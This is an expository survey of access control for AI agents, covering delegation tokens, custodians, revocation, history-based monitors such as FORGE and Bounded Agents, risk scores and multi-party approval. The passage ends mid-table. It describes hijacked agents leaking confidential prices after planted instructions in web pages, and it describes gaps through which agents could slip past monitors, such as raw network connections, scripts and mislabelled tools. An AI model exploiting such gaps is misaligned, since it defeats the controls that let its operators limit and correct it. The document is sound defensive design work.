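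A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short value. Anyone with the key and the message can calculate the same value, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the value to the key. Suppose the ordering service has a root key *K*, which it keeps to itself. It issues the employee's software a macaroon with a random identifier, and each later holder adds restrictions, which Birgisson and colleagues call caveats:

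```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount ≤ $1,500")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 15:00")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "supplier = Norwood Computers")
```

The employee's software receives the identifier and s0, which allow any order. It adds the limits on amount and time, and gives the purchasing agent the identifier, the two restrictions and s2. After choosing a supplier, the agent adds the third restriction and passes the macaroon to a separate checkout agent, with s3 as the signature. Each holder passes on only the latest signature.

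When an order arrives, the ordering service repeats the calculations from *K* and the identifier and compares its result with s3. It then checks the order against all three restrictions. If the checkout agent has changed "$1,500" to "$15,000", the results won't match. To delete the supplier restriction, the agent would need s2, which it cannot work out from s3. It could add the restriction "amount ≤ $15,000", but this would have no effect because the order must satisfy every restriction. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines the security such schemes should provide.

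However, the purchasing agent still has s2, so it can order from any supplier. Narrowing a macaroon restricts only those who receive the narrower version, so the employee's software has to add the $1,500 limit before the agent receives any version. Two orders of $1,400 would each satisfy that limit, so capping the total still requires a shared record of purchases.

In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, a web forum can access blocks 100 to 500 of a storage service for a week. The forum gives one user a macaroon for block 235 alone, without asking the storage service. This macaroon expires sooner and works only from a single network address. A restriction can also require fresh proof from a third party, such as a service that confirms nobody has revoked the macaroon.

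Macaroons are fast enough that each can expire after a few seconds, but as Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge, only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it. If the ordering service gave *K* to a payment service so that it could check macaroons too, the payment service could also forge them.

### Signed chains of delegation

*AIP: Agent Identity Protocol* (Prakash, 2026) avoids this problem by using public-key signatures. Whoever starts the task signs the first block of a token, which lists the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates the task adds and signs another block, which may only narrow the earlier limits and must give a reason for the delegation. Any service can verify the chain with the signers' public keys but cannot use those keys to forge a block.

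In Prakash's example, an orchestrating agent may use any tool and spend up to $5.00. It delegates to a research agent that may search and browse for up to $0.50, and that agent creates a temporary assistant that may only search, for up to $0.10. The assistant finishes by adding a signed record that it spent $0.03. The signature identifies who made the record, but by default nobody else confirms the amount.

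The cryptography adds little overhead. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and a token with five delegations takes less than a millisecond to verify. On calls to an MCP server over HTTP, AIP's single-delegation format added 0.22 milliseconds. In ten runs with two agents using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average total of 2,749 (0.086%). Prakash ran these tests on one machine, so they leave out network delays between agents in different companies.

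Prakash also tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, including forged tokens, expired tokens and attempts to use a tool outside the token's scope. AIP rejected all 600. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, but not excessive delegation or delegation without a stated reason. They have no rules about either, so the comparison somewhat favours AIP. The tests show that the software enforces its own rules, but are weaker evidence that it would stop attackers who look for a way around them.

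Someone who copies an AIP token may be able to replay it until it expires. The first version of the protocol has no working revocation system and relies instead on token lifetimes of under an hour. A budget applies to each token separately, and the verifier does not add up what an agent has spent. The protocol also does not address harmful actions within the permitted scope.

### Keeping the secret away from the agent

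Even a narrow token can be used more than once. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, note that proof of possession does not prevent this, because the agent has the private key as well as the token. In their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, a custodian (a service that holds secrets and uses them on an agent's behalf) performs one approved operation and returns the result, without giving the agent the token or the key.

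To buy the laptop, the purchasing agent sends the custodian a proposal with the supplier, model, price, delivery address, expiry time and number of times the custodian may carry it out. The custodian generates a random value that it will accept only once, and sends this value and the proposal to the employee's phone. The phone displays the proposal, and she approves it with a passkey.

Using the passkey does two things. It signs a value that depends on the exact operation, and it produces a key that can unlock the custodian's encrypted store of secrets. If *o* is the operation, *r* the random value and H a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint, the signed value is

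β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)),

where ‖ means joining values together and the label marks what the signature is for. The custodian calculates β again from the operation it has received. If the agent has changed $1,450 to $14,500 since the employee approved it, the new β won't match her signature. Otherwise, the custodian unlocks the secret, places the order and sends the agent a confirmation.

This works only if the proposal includes every detail that matters. If it left out the delivery address, the agent could change the address after approval without affecting β. The protection also fails if the result passed back to the agent contains a secret. For instance, if the employee approves an operation that creates a new API key and the custodian returns the service's whole response, the agent will receive the key.

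Yu and colleagues measured 1.21 milliseconds for a call through the custodian, compared with 0.45 for a direct one. They simulated the passkey in software, so the figure excludes the time a person takes to read and approve the request. Waiting for approval of every small operation would be impractical, so the protocol also permits standing grants, such as permission to read an inbox repeatedly until a set time. A hijacked agent still cannot take the secret elsewhere, but it can have the custodian use the secret repeatedly within the limits of the grant.

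A custodian is an attractive target because it holds the company's secrets in one place. Someone who steals its stored files gets only encrypted data, because the unlocking keys come from users' passkeys. But someone who controls the custodian during an operation can read its memory. By then the custodian has decrypted the whole protected store, not just the secret it needs, so a single laptop order could expose every secret. In the default design, the attacker could also copy unlocking keys for users' other passkeys, and these keep working until the custodian next replaces them. A standing grant increases the risk because the custodian keeps the unlocking key for as long as the grant lasts.

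Yu and colleagues recommend running the custodian inside hardware that isolates its memory even from the machine's operator. After a break-in, the company would also have to replace the secrets themselves, because re-encrypting an API key protects only the stored copy. The ordering service will accept a stolen copy until someone cancels the key. The custodian also carries out whatever the employee signs, so it offers no protection against a bad order she approves.

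### Limits on requests

A limit on the number of requests can be much tighter than a limit on time. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri et al., 2025) uses both for agents that contact each other, such as two calendar agents arranging a meeting. Users register their agents with a central service called the Provider and write a policy for each agent that lists who may contact it and how many one-time keys each contact may collect.

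Suppose a supplier's agent wants to contact the purchasing agent. The Provider checks the purchasing agent's policy and releases a one-time key, which the two agents use to establish a shared secret. The purchasing agent then sends a token containing an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the supplier agent's public key. Later messages go directly between the agents. Once the token reaches either limit, the supplier's agent has to ask the Provider for another one-time key.

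In one example policy, a colleague's calendar agent may collect 15 keys. If each resulting token allows ten requests, the agent can make at most 150 before the user has to permit more. Someone who took over the agent just after it received a token could make ten requests with it, whereas a 15-minute limit alone would allow 4,500 on average.

Tighter limits make agents contact the Provider more often. Making 100 requests requires contacting it 100 times if each token allows one request, but only twice if each allows 50. In tests with ten requests per token, and with the agents and the Provider on three continents, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took at least 28 seconds. The language models' work took up most of the task time, so the delay from a ten-request limit looks acceptable for tasks like these.

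Syros and colleagues also tested eight attacks. SAGA blocked seven, including attempts to use expired tokens and tokens issued to other agents. In the eighth, a malicious agent had a valid token, and SAGA let it communicate until the token expired or ran out of requests. A compromised agent can also use any tokens it already has and contact anyone whose policy permits it. A user who notices the compromise can block the agent from collecting more keys, but a token already in use may keep working until it reaches its limits, because the Provider does not handle messages between agents.

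The design also assumes that the Provider follows the rules. The Provider could observe who contacts whom, and a dishonest one could release keys to agents that a user had blocked.

### Sending out a revocation

A service that verifies tokens by itself will accept a cancelled token until it expires, because the token's signature remains valid. To detect the cancellation sooner, the service can check every token with the authorisation server, download a list of cancelled tokens, or subscribe to alerts through a system such as the Shared Signals Framework.

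Alerts take time to work. If a monitoring system needs a minute to notice strange behaviour and the alert takes another 30 seconds to arrive, an agent making ten calls a second will have made 900 calls by then. Any service that doesn't subscribe to the alerts will continue to accept the token. The authorisation server also has to stop renewing the agent's tokens.

Expiry is a backup for alerts that arrive late or not at all, since a 15-minute token stops working without one. Kasselman and colleagues go further and describe short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. That is reasonable for an agent that can only read a product catalogue, but waiting up to 15 minutes for a token to expire could be expensive if the agent can pay suppliers.

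### Revocation when agents share helpers

A company that uses several agents also has to work out which of them a revocation should affect. Suppose its purchasing agent and travel agent both delegate work to a payments agent, which delegates to a receipts agent. The company then withdraws the purchasing agent's permission to use the payments agent. Cancelling the payments agent and everything below it would also stop the travel agent from paying for hotels.

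Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat these delegations as a graph, in which the agents are points and each delegation is an arrow. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point. If reach(*G*) is the set of agents that have authority in graph *G*, withdrawing the delegation *e* should cancel

*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

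which means every agent that had authority before the withdrawal and has none after it. Here that set is empty, because the payments and receipts agents can still trace their authority through the travel agent.

Revocation can also miss agents that should lose access. Suppose another company runs the receipts agent and there is no travel agent, so the receipts agent's only authority comes through the payments agent. If the first company cancels only the agents in its own records, it will stop the payments agent but miss the receipts agent.

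Cancelling delegations one at a time can also leave agents with authority they should have lost. Suppose the company withdraws both the purchasing agent's delegation and the travel agent's delegation to the payments agent. If its software checks each withdrawal separately, it finds an alternative path both times and cancels nobody's authority. But the two withdrawals together leave no path, so the payments and receipts agents should both lose their authority.

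Liu and colleagues used LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, to run 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received authority from several others. Across the 500 runs, there were 320 cases in which cancelling everything downstream would have cut off a shared agent that still had another source of authority. Their method preserved access in all of them. This confirms that the software follows the rule, but it does not show how often the problem arises in companies, because the researchers chose the workflows.

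A service has to apply the rule to each permission separately. If the purchasing agent delegated the power to pay suppliers and the travel agent delegated only the power to pay hotels, the payments agent should lose the first power and keep the second. The rule also suits a change of plan better than a break-in. If an attacker controls the payments agent, the company needs to cancel that agent entirely, however many others still trust it. Liu and colleagues don't cover how to deliver revocations quickly, and a service can apply the rule only to revocations it has received.

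### What revocation cannot recall

Suppose that at 10:03 the hijacked purchasing agent orders ten laptops and emails the supplier contracts to an outside address. A monitoring system raises an alarm at 10:04, and within five seconds every service rejects the agent's tokens, but the order and the email have already gone out. The company can ask the supplier to cancel the order, and the answer will depend on the supplier's terms and whether the laptops have shipped.

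The recipient of the email still has the contracts after the agent loses access to them. If one of them contained a password, the company must change that password too. In response to NIST's August post, a commenter from Atsign claimed that the company's system can extend revocation to data it has already delivered. This could work while the recipient uses software that checks for permission each time it opens a file, but it could not erase what the recipient had already read or copied elsewhere.

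Some effects of an agent's actions are still pending when permission is revoked. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a queued message whose approval is withdrawn before it is sent. A mail service that checked permission only when the agent queued the message will still send it, but one that checks again just before sending can stop it. They also note that an agent may keep a saved copy of a document after losing access to the original, and that an agent may continue delegated work after the agent that delegated it has changed its plan.

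Revocation can make it harder to find out what happened. If it takes effect after the agent has sent an order but before the supplier's confirmation arrives, the company may not know whether the order went through, and the agent no longer has permission to check. Someone else has to ask the supplier before anyone reorders. If the ordering service had held new orders for ten minutes before passing them on, the company could have cancelled the order for the ten laptops at 10:04 without involving the supplier.

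## Formal models of behaviour-dependent permissions

A conventional permission check returns the same result regardless of what the agent did before. If the purchasing agent may read supplier prices and may send email, the check allows both actions, even when the agent reads one supplier's confidential prices and emails them to another. Someone could prevent the email by revoking a permission, but only if they noticed the danger in the seconds between the two actions. A behaviour-dependent permission changes automatically, according to a rule the company wrote beforehand.

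A static check has three inputs, and a history-based check adds two more:

```
static:         decision = f(user, resource, operation)
history-based:  decision = f(user, resource, operation, past actions, system state)
```

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) expresses the history-based check as a function π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ), where *A* is the agent, *P* is the path of steps it has completed, *s*\* is the step it proposes to take next, and Σ is a record shared by all the company's agents. The function returns the probability that the proposed step would break a policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action, and returns either 0 or 1. A written instruction such as "never email prices to outsiders" doesn't fit the function, because it makes a bad step less likely without checking any step.

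Software can keep a short summary of the path and update it after each step, so the check doesn't have to reread the whole path every time. The summary could include the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has approved anything, and the number of steps so far. Kaptein and colleagues also require the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the decision.

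### The Chinese Wall and security automata

Permissions that depend on a user's past actions are much older than AI agents. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash formalised a rule from British financial services. A consultant may start with any client, but once she has read one bank's confidential files, she may not read a competing bank's. She may still read an oil company's files, because the oil company doesn't compete with the bank.

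The model groups files by company, and groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. The system records what each consultant has read. It lets her open a file if she has already read files from that company, or if she has read nothing from any company in that company's class. She may write to a company's files only if she has no access to another company's confidential information. Otherwise, she could copy a bank's secrets into an oil company's files, where a colleague who advises a competing bank might read them.

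The Chinese Wall model restricts which files a person may combine. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that the model doesn't restrict combinations of actions across different tools, such as reading a file and then sending an email, or model how authority passes down a chain of agents.

Schneider gave a more general account in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it observes a program's steps and can stop the program before any of them. He described the monitor as a security automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. One example policy forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows both reading and sending. The first read moves it to a state with no rule for sending, so the monitor stops the program if it then tries to send.

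A monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point in a single run and nothing later can undo it. One example is "Never email outsiders after reading confidential prices". "Eventually send finance the receipt" is not a safety property, because the agent might still send the receipt however long it delays. If the policy set a deadline of 5 p.m., the monitor could detect that the agent had missed it, but stopping the agent then would not get the receipt to finance.

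Such a monitor also cannot enforce strict secrecy. Showing that an email reveals nothing about the prices would require comparing it with the email the agent would have written if the prices had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. It can enforce a cruder rule that forbids all outside email once the agent has read the prices, but this blocks some harmless messages.

### Confidential prices and outside email

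Suppose the purchasing agent reads a confidential price list at 10:00. At 10:02 it opens a reseller's page, which contains a planted instruction to email the prices to an outside address. Under Schneider's two-state automaton, adapted to outside email, the monitor blocks the message even if the model tries to follow the instruction. The agent can still send the receipt to finance, since that address is internal. But it can't email another supplier to ask about delivery times, even if the message contains no prices.

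Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, try to block fewer harmless actions by tracking what might have influenced each one. Their monitor, FORGE, builds an event graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from one event to a later one that may depend on it. The company writes its policy in Datalog, a logic language that researchers first developed for querying databases. A policy for the price list could look like this:

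```
Confidential(e) :- PriceFile(e).
Confidential(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Confidential(f).
Deny(a)         :- EmailToOutsider(a), Confidential(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line labels the result of reading the price file as confidential. The next line passes that label to anything that depends on a confidential event, however many steps later. The last line blocks an email to an outsider if the email has that label.

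For a single agent, this policy often gives the same answer as the automaton. FORGE treats each output of a language model as dependent on every message in its input history, so after 10:00 the label applies to everything the agent writes while the price list remains in that history. The graph is more useful when several agents work at once. An agent that has never received the prices can email a supplier at 10:05, while an agent that received a summary of them cannot. A monitor that used only a chronological log would have to treat both emails alike.

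Palumbo and colleagues' own example is more permissive, because it blocks an outside email only if the message depends on both sensitive data and untrusted text. The purchasing agent could therefore email a supplier at 10:01, but not after it opened the reseller's page. This rule protects against planted instructions, but not against a model that, without being told to, quotes one supplier's prices to another as a bargaining tactic.

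FORGE guarantees that an action never takes place if the policy derives a `Deny` for it, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the facts it uses describe the events and their dependencies accurately. A missing arrow in the graph may allow the prices to leak, while an unnecessary one may block a harmless email. Datalog always finishes on a finite set of facts and gives one answer. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also translates an agent's history into Datalog, but for probabilistic checks.

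Kaptein and colleagues would give the email a graded score. If the price list has a sensitivity of 3 on a scale that ends at 4, any later message to an outsider scores 0.75. The company sets the thresholds at which the software allows the action, pauses it for human review, or ends the task. The software must calculate the score before the email goes out to prevent a violation. A company that uses another firm's agent and receives only its logs can apply the same policy afterwards, but only to find violations.

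### The six conditions of Bounded Agents

Muruaga's model combines history with the identity and delegation checks of earlier sections. A service outside the language model allows an action only if all six conditions hold:

| Condition | What the service checks when the purchasing agent acts |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has a verified identity in the chain that starts with the employee |
| Scope, combinations and budgets | The action, resource and type of data are in scope, the action completes no prohibited combination, and it stays within the session's budgets |
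| Context | The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so nobody can replay it in another session |
| Approval | If the action's estimated impact is high, someone has approved that exact action |
| Evidence | The audit log is available to record the action |
| Intent | The action fits the purpose that the employee declared at the start |

The service normally refuses a request when information is missing. For example, the agent can't act when the log is down. The exception is the intent condition, which the service skips when nobody has declared a purpose.

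A scope in this model has four parts, *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*): the permitted resources, action types and classes of data, and the prohibited combinations of actions. When one agent delegates to another, the service combines the sender's scope with the scope of the recipient's role:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

The recipient gets only the permissions in both scopes, and all the prohibitions in either. This extends attenuation from single actions to combinations of actions.

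For the price list, *X* would contain the pair "read confidential data" and "send outside the company". The pair has no order, so whichever action comes first rules out the other. If the agent emailed a supplier at 9:55, it can't open the price list at 10:00, whereas the automaton would allow the read and refuse only later emails. Pairs also don't block some longer routes. An agent might read the prices, write them into a shared document and pass that document on through an internal message, which the pair doesn't cover. To block such routes, the model can prohibit ordered sequences of three or more action types.

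Muruaga proves that no series of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome if, for each such outcome, *X* contains at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. To reach the outcome, the agent would have to take both actions in such a pair. When it proposed the later one, the earlier one would already be in its history, so the service would refuse.

The theorem assumes that the list of prohibited pairs is complete and does not change during the session, and that the service decides requests one at a time. The history resets with each session, so an agent that reads the prices in one session and keeps a copy can email them in the next.

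Another theorem concerns what Muruaga calls the blast radius. The company gives each resource a number between 0 and 1 for the damage its misuse could cause, and gives each agent a limited allowance. An agent can reach a resource only if it is in the agent's scope and its number fits within the remaining allowance. Muruaga proves that a sub-agent can never reach more than its parent agent if scopes only narrow, the sub-agent's allowance is no larger than its parent's, and everything the parent has already used counts against the sub-agent's allowance from the start. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent therefore gains only that sub-agent's reach, which may equal its parent's.

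### Two sub-agents with $1,500 each

The blast-radius theorem compares each sub-agent only with its parent, so it does not limit what several sub-agents spend together. Suppose the employee allows $1,500 in total, and the purchasing agent asks two sub-agents to try different shops, giving each a token with a $1,500 limit. Both tokens are valid because neither exceeds the original limit, and each shop receives an acceptable order. If each sub-agent buys a $1,500 laptop, the company owes $3,000.

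A shared record of spending helps only if the sub-agents can't both consult it before either has changed it:

| Step | Sub-agent A | Sub-agent B | Recorded spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds $1,500 left | | $0 |
| 2 | | Finds $1,500 left | $0 |
| 3 | Buys a laptop for $1,500 | | $1,500 |
| 4 | | Buys a laptop for $1,500 | $3,000 |

The reservation that Zhou and Zhang propose has to happen in the same indivisible step as the check:

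```
if spent + reserved + price ≤ 1,500:
    reserved = reserved + price
    allow the order
else:
    refuse
```

Sub-agent A's request now reserves the whole $1,500. B's request would bring the total to $3,000, so the service refuses it. If A's shop confirms the sale, the service moves the money from "reserved" to "spent", and if the shop rejects the order, the service makes the money available again. If the shop never answers, the reservation stays, and B can't buy anything even though A may have bought nothing. The company could avoid the shared record by giving each sub-agent $750, but then neither could afford the laptop.

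Existing designs cover only parts of this. Bounded Agents includes a budget for the number of irreversible actions but none for the amount of money spent. A limit of one irreversible action would stop the second purchase but still allow a single purchase of $3,000. In the system Kaptein and colleagues describe, the shared record may lag briefly when many agents act at once, and they concede that it may miss violations during that delay. For a budget, such a delay recreates the problem in the table.

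*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes software that runs an action only once however many identical requests arrive, and reports a test with a million duplicates. This prevents a simple retry from buying the same laptop twice. But if the two sub-agents choose different models, their requests aren't identical, and both orders go through unless the system also checks total spending. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) handles uncertain outcomes with the caution a budget requires. If its system crashes partway through an action, it treats the single-use approval as used unless it can show that the action never started.

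### Three meanings of intent

Several of these designs allow or refuse actions according to "intent", but the word can refer to three different things.

It may mean the goal the user stated, such as "buy one laptop for at most $1,500". The goal comes from someone with the authority to set it, but it doesn't specify which shops the agent may use or which files it may read. It may also mean a plan that the user approved: read the catalogue, order a particular laptop from Norwood Computers and email the receipt to finance. Software can compare each action with the plan, but if the laptop is out of stock, somebody has to approve a new plan. Or it may mean a purpose that an AI model infers from the task and the agent's actions. An inferred purpose can adapt to new circumstances, but nobody has agreed to it.

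Muruaga uses something close to an approved plan. Before the agent starts, whoever begins the session declares an objective, the resources and actions the task may involve, and anything it must avoid. The service checks that the declaration fits within the agent's scope, so it can't add a resource or an action type. But it can lift a ban on combining two actions by explicitly authorising both. If the employee declares that the agent will read the price list and email suppliers, the rule against combining the two no longer applies in that session, and an attacker could exploit this with a planted instruction. A declaration can't lift a ban on a longer sequence. Muruaga's claim that intent "only restricts, never widens" is therefore true of single actions but not of pairs.

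Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, propose judging risky requests by their inferred purpose. A separate model scores how well a request fits the written task and the agent's current situation. A risky request that fits might go ahead with extra logging, while one that doesn't would be refused or sent for human review. They say the model must run outside the agent's own reasoning, because a planted instruction could otherwise mislead both. But the model still has to read information about the situation, and an attacker may have written part of it. They present the design as a proposal that has not yet been validated.

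Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that guides a choice and a source entitled to grant authority, which shows how much weight each kind of intent should carry. Restricting a source's answers doesn't entitle it to grant authority. In one example, a workflow asks a source whether a draft has approval for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". A "yes" can result in confidential data leaving the company, so the system has to establish that the source was entitled to give that answer.

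A company can grant such a role in advance, for instance by letting an agent follow a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions. An inferred purpose has not been authorised in this way, so it can reasonably be used to block an action or send it for review, but should not be used to extend what the agent may do. The roles become harder to keep apart as agents summarise documents for each other, because a summary can combine a fact from a web page with a manager's approval without recording the source of each.

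### Risk scores and mandatory checks

Kurtz and Krawiecka's design flags requests as risky by combining four scores: the sensitivity of the data, how hard the action is to reverse, how far it departs from the agent's usual behaviour, and how well it fits the task. Each organisation chooses its own weights and threshold.

Averaging scores can hide a failure. Suppose an order gets 1.0 for the agent's identity, 1.0 for the price and 0.2 for the recipient of the receipt, where 1.0 is best. The average is 0.73, which clears a threshold of 0.7, although the receipt is going to the wrong person. Requiring at least 0.7 on every check would have blocked the order.

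Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, works out when the two approaches agree. Let each warning signal *mᵢ* be 1 if it detects a problem and 0 if it does not, and give it a positive weight *wᵢ*. A scoring rule refuses an action when

Σ *wᵢmᵢ* ≥ τ,

where τ is a positive threshold. If each signal can occur on its own, this rule makes the same decisions as one that refuses after any warning exactly when τ is no larger than the smallest weight. A single warning is then always enough. If τ is larger than some weight, an action that triggers only that warning will get through. Zabolotnii cites an example from a vendor's documentation in which the threshold was 0.6. A message that was 85% likely to be a request for login details scored only 0.38, so the system neither quarantined it nor sent it for review.

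Requiring every check to pass also blocks more legitimate actions. If ten independent checks each wrongly fail 1% of legitimate actions, together they block about 9.6%. Neither the strict rule nor a score can respond to a problem that no signal detects. When another company's model generated 79 new violations without access to Zabolotnii's checks, the strict rule and the best-tuned score let through the same 35, some of which the checks were not designed to cover.

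The formula that Kaptein and colleagues use to combine policies avoids averaging:

*v* = 1 − ∏(1 − π*ⱼ*).

If any policy returns 1, the combined score *v* is also 1, so low scores from other policies can't offset a violation that is certain. But minor concerns accumulate, and five policies that each return 0.2 give a combined score of 0.67. This score is a true probability only if the policies fail independently. Two policies that react to the same email would count it twice. The working system described in the paper comes from Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work. Its scores indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has yet matched them to actual violation rates.

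They also propose a budget for the total risk across all agents, but count only the score of each task's last step. Under their example rule for leaks, an agent could send a risky email, save a harmless note and finish with a score of zero. An organisation would have to carry the email's score forward for the budget to be of much use.

Even *Bounded Agents* uses a weighted score in one place, to decide whether an action needs approval. The score adds up ratings for irreversibility, blast radius and sensitivity. With equal weights, a completely irreversible action rated 0.1 on the other two would score 0.4, so it would need no approval if the threshold were 0.5.

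A behavioural baseline describes what an agent normally does, including when it works, whom it contacts, how much data it moves and which tools it combines. It can reveal problems that nobody thought to prohibit, such as a purchasing agent that downloads 400 contracts at 3 a.m. But a new agent has no baseline, and a legitimate new task may look abnormal. An attacker can also stay within normal behaviour by steering the agent into a $1,499 purchase from a familiar supplier. Kaptein and colleagues add that an agent's behaviour can drift through many small changes that each stay below the threshold. Baselines and scores are best suited to triggering extra scrutiny. As Zabolotnii argues, a good score should not override a failed mandatory check.

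### Whether identity systems can authorise single actions

Fatmi argues that companies need a separate layer to control whether a particular action goes ahead, because identity systems only establish who may act. Faramesh, the software that provides this layer, first translates each proposed action into a standard form, so "Deploy the payments service to production" and a differently worded tool call for the same deployment should produce the same fingerprint. It then permits, refuses or postpones the action, and the tool runs it only with a signed permit for that fingerprint.

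He and Yu make a similar argument about cloud systems. They write that giving an agent a fixed role means trusting whatever it later decides to do with that role. In their design, a broker controls the power to make changes, and the agent receives a certificate for one operation, such as opening a network port to a certain range of addresses. Before the change, the broker verifies that the certificate is genuine, current, unused and unrevoked, that it matches the request, and that the system hasn't changed in a relevant way. If an administrator has shut down that part of the network since the approval, the broker refuses. If every check passes, the broker creates a short-lived credential for the operation and carries it out.

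Their criticism is fair for agents with broad, static roles, but not for identity systems in general. An OAuth token can already limit an order to one laptop and a maximum price, and a transaction token can fix the amount. A request to Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, can include context such as the price of an order, so a policy service can approve one order and refuse the next from the same agent. Fatmi nevertheless describes Cedar as dealing with static principals, actions and resources.

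He and Yu's broker also depends on the identity systems they criticise. It gets its short-lived credentials from the cloud platform and uses the platform's access conditions wherever these can express the limits. It can prevent unauthorised changes only if the platform rejects changes from any other source, except a separate emergency route.

A token by itself can't reflect what happens after the authorisation server issues it. If the agent opens the price list at 10:05, a token issued at 10:00 will still allow it to send email. Muruaga argues that OAuth's detailed requests and token exchange don't specify which combinations of actions to prohibit or how earlier actions should affect later ones. This criticism is narrower than Fatmi's and more convincing. A company can fill the gap by supplying the agent's history to a policy service that checks every action, which could be part of its identity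 system or a separate product. Fatmi has an interest in which option companies choose, as do He and Yu, because they all describe systems from their own organisations.

### Unseen actions, wrong descriptions and wrong policies

The guarantees described so far cover only actions that the monitor can intercept. FORGE's guarantees do not apply, for example, if an agent opens a raw network connection instead of using the email tool. Agents that can write and run code are particularly hard to cover. If an agent runs a script that reads and uploads the price list, the monitor may record a single step called "run script". Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such code in a restricted environment that exposes each system call to the policy check, though they regard connecting the environment to the check as an unsolved engineering problem. The agent's reply can also leak information if the monitor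 checks only its tool calls.

A monitor can intercept every call and still misclassify what a call does. Muruaga's proof treats actions as types, so somebody has to decide which type each tool belongs to. In one of his tests, two tools that sent data outside were labelled "write", so the rule against sending data outside did not apply to them. Descriptions also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool may start forwarding data to another company while its name and inputs stay the same. They propose that each tool come with a contract listing the resources it can access, the data it can send, who can receive that data and what it can change. A contract that lists too much will block useful work, and one that leaves something out will let violations through.

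Restrictions can also disappear between the policy and the software that enforces it. Suppose the employee allows the agent to send one summary to Alice, but the mail service's credential says only "may send email". The service will check the credential correctly and deliver the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as

α(ℰ(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

Here *P* is the approved policy, *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, and ℰ gives all the effects those controls would allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is what the policy permits. A message to Bob is in the set on the left but not the one on the right, so the implementation is wrong. Software can run this check for simple policies, but only if α describes the tools correctly and the agent cannot bypass the controls.

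None of this helps if the policy is wrong. Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to translate written rules into Datalog. Because the model may omit or invent a condition, they check that every written requirement has a corresponding rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. This check can't detect requirements missing from the text.

Muruaga's theorem has the same limit, because it assumes a complete list of prohibited combinations. Muruaga suggests measuring completeness as the share of prohibited outcomes that the list covers, but people have to identify those outcomes first. If nobody at the company has considered that an agent could put confidential prices in an order's delivery notes, the list can score 100% and still let the agent send those prices to the supplier.

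## The theory and design of multi-party authorisation

Multi-party authorisation lets an action proceed only when a set number of distinct parties have approved it. This gives a company more chances to catch problems its rules don't cover, though the action has to wait for the approvers. For example, if a policy doesn't cover delivery notes, an agent can put confidential prices in them, but a person who reads the order before it goes out may notice.

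### Separation of duties and the two-person rule

Clark and Wilson, in a 1987 paper comparing commercial and military computer security, divide a purchase into authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. An employee who can do all four can order from a company that doesn't exist and pay it for goods that never arrive. If a different person does each step, they would have to conspire to commit the same fraud. This is called separation of duties. Letting one AI agent both place orders and confirm deliveries can undo it, because a single planted instruction may then achieve what used to take several dishonest employees.

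A company can separate duties statically by letting one clerk only enter payments and another only approve them. Under dynamic separation, either clerk may do either job, but nobody may approve a payment they entered. The software therefore has to record who entered each payment. Nash and Poland describe a widely used commercial product that enforced separation of duties for financial transactions, although it met neither the US government's security criteria of the time nor Clark and Wilson's rules.

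The two-person rule requires two people to take part in the same action. In Minuteman nuclear missile crews, both operators must agree that a launch order is valid. They then turn two keys at once, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. Software needs some equivalent of that distance, because one person or one agent can easily use two accounts.

### Approvals, split secrets and threshold signatures

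Suppose a company requires any two of three managers to approve an order above $10,000. The simplest design is a server that holds the payment key, checks each manager's login and uses the key once it has two approvals. The company can easily change the rule, and the log records who approved what. But anyone who takes over the server can use the key without any manager's approval.

Secret sharing splits the key so that no manager holds all of it. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, relied on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Let the secret be 7, and do all the arithmetic modulo 11, so that numbers wrap round to 0 after 10. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 3, and gives each manager a point on the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*:

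| Manager | *x* | 7 + 3*x* | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 10 | 10 |
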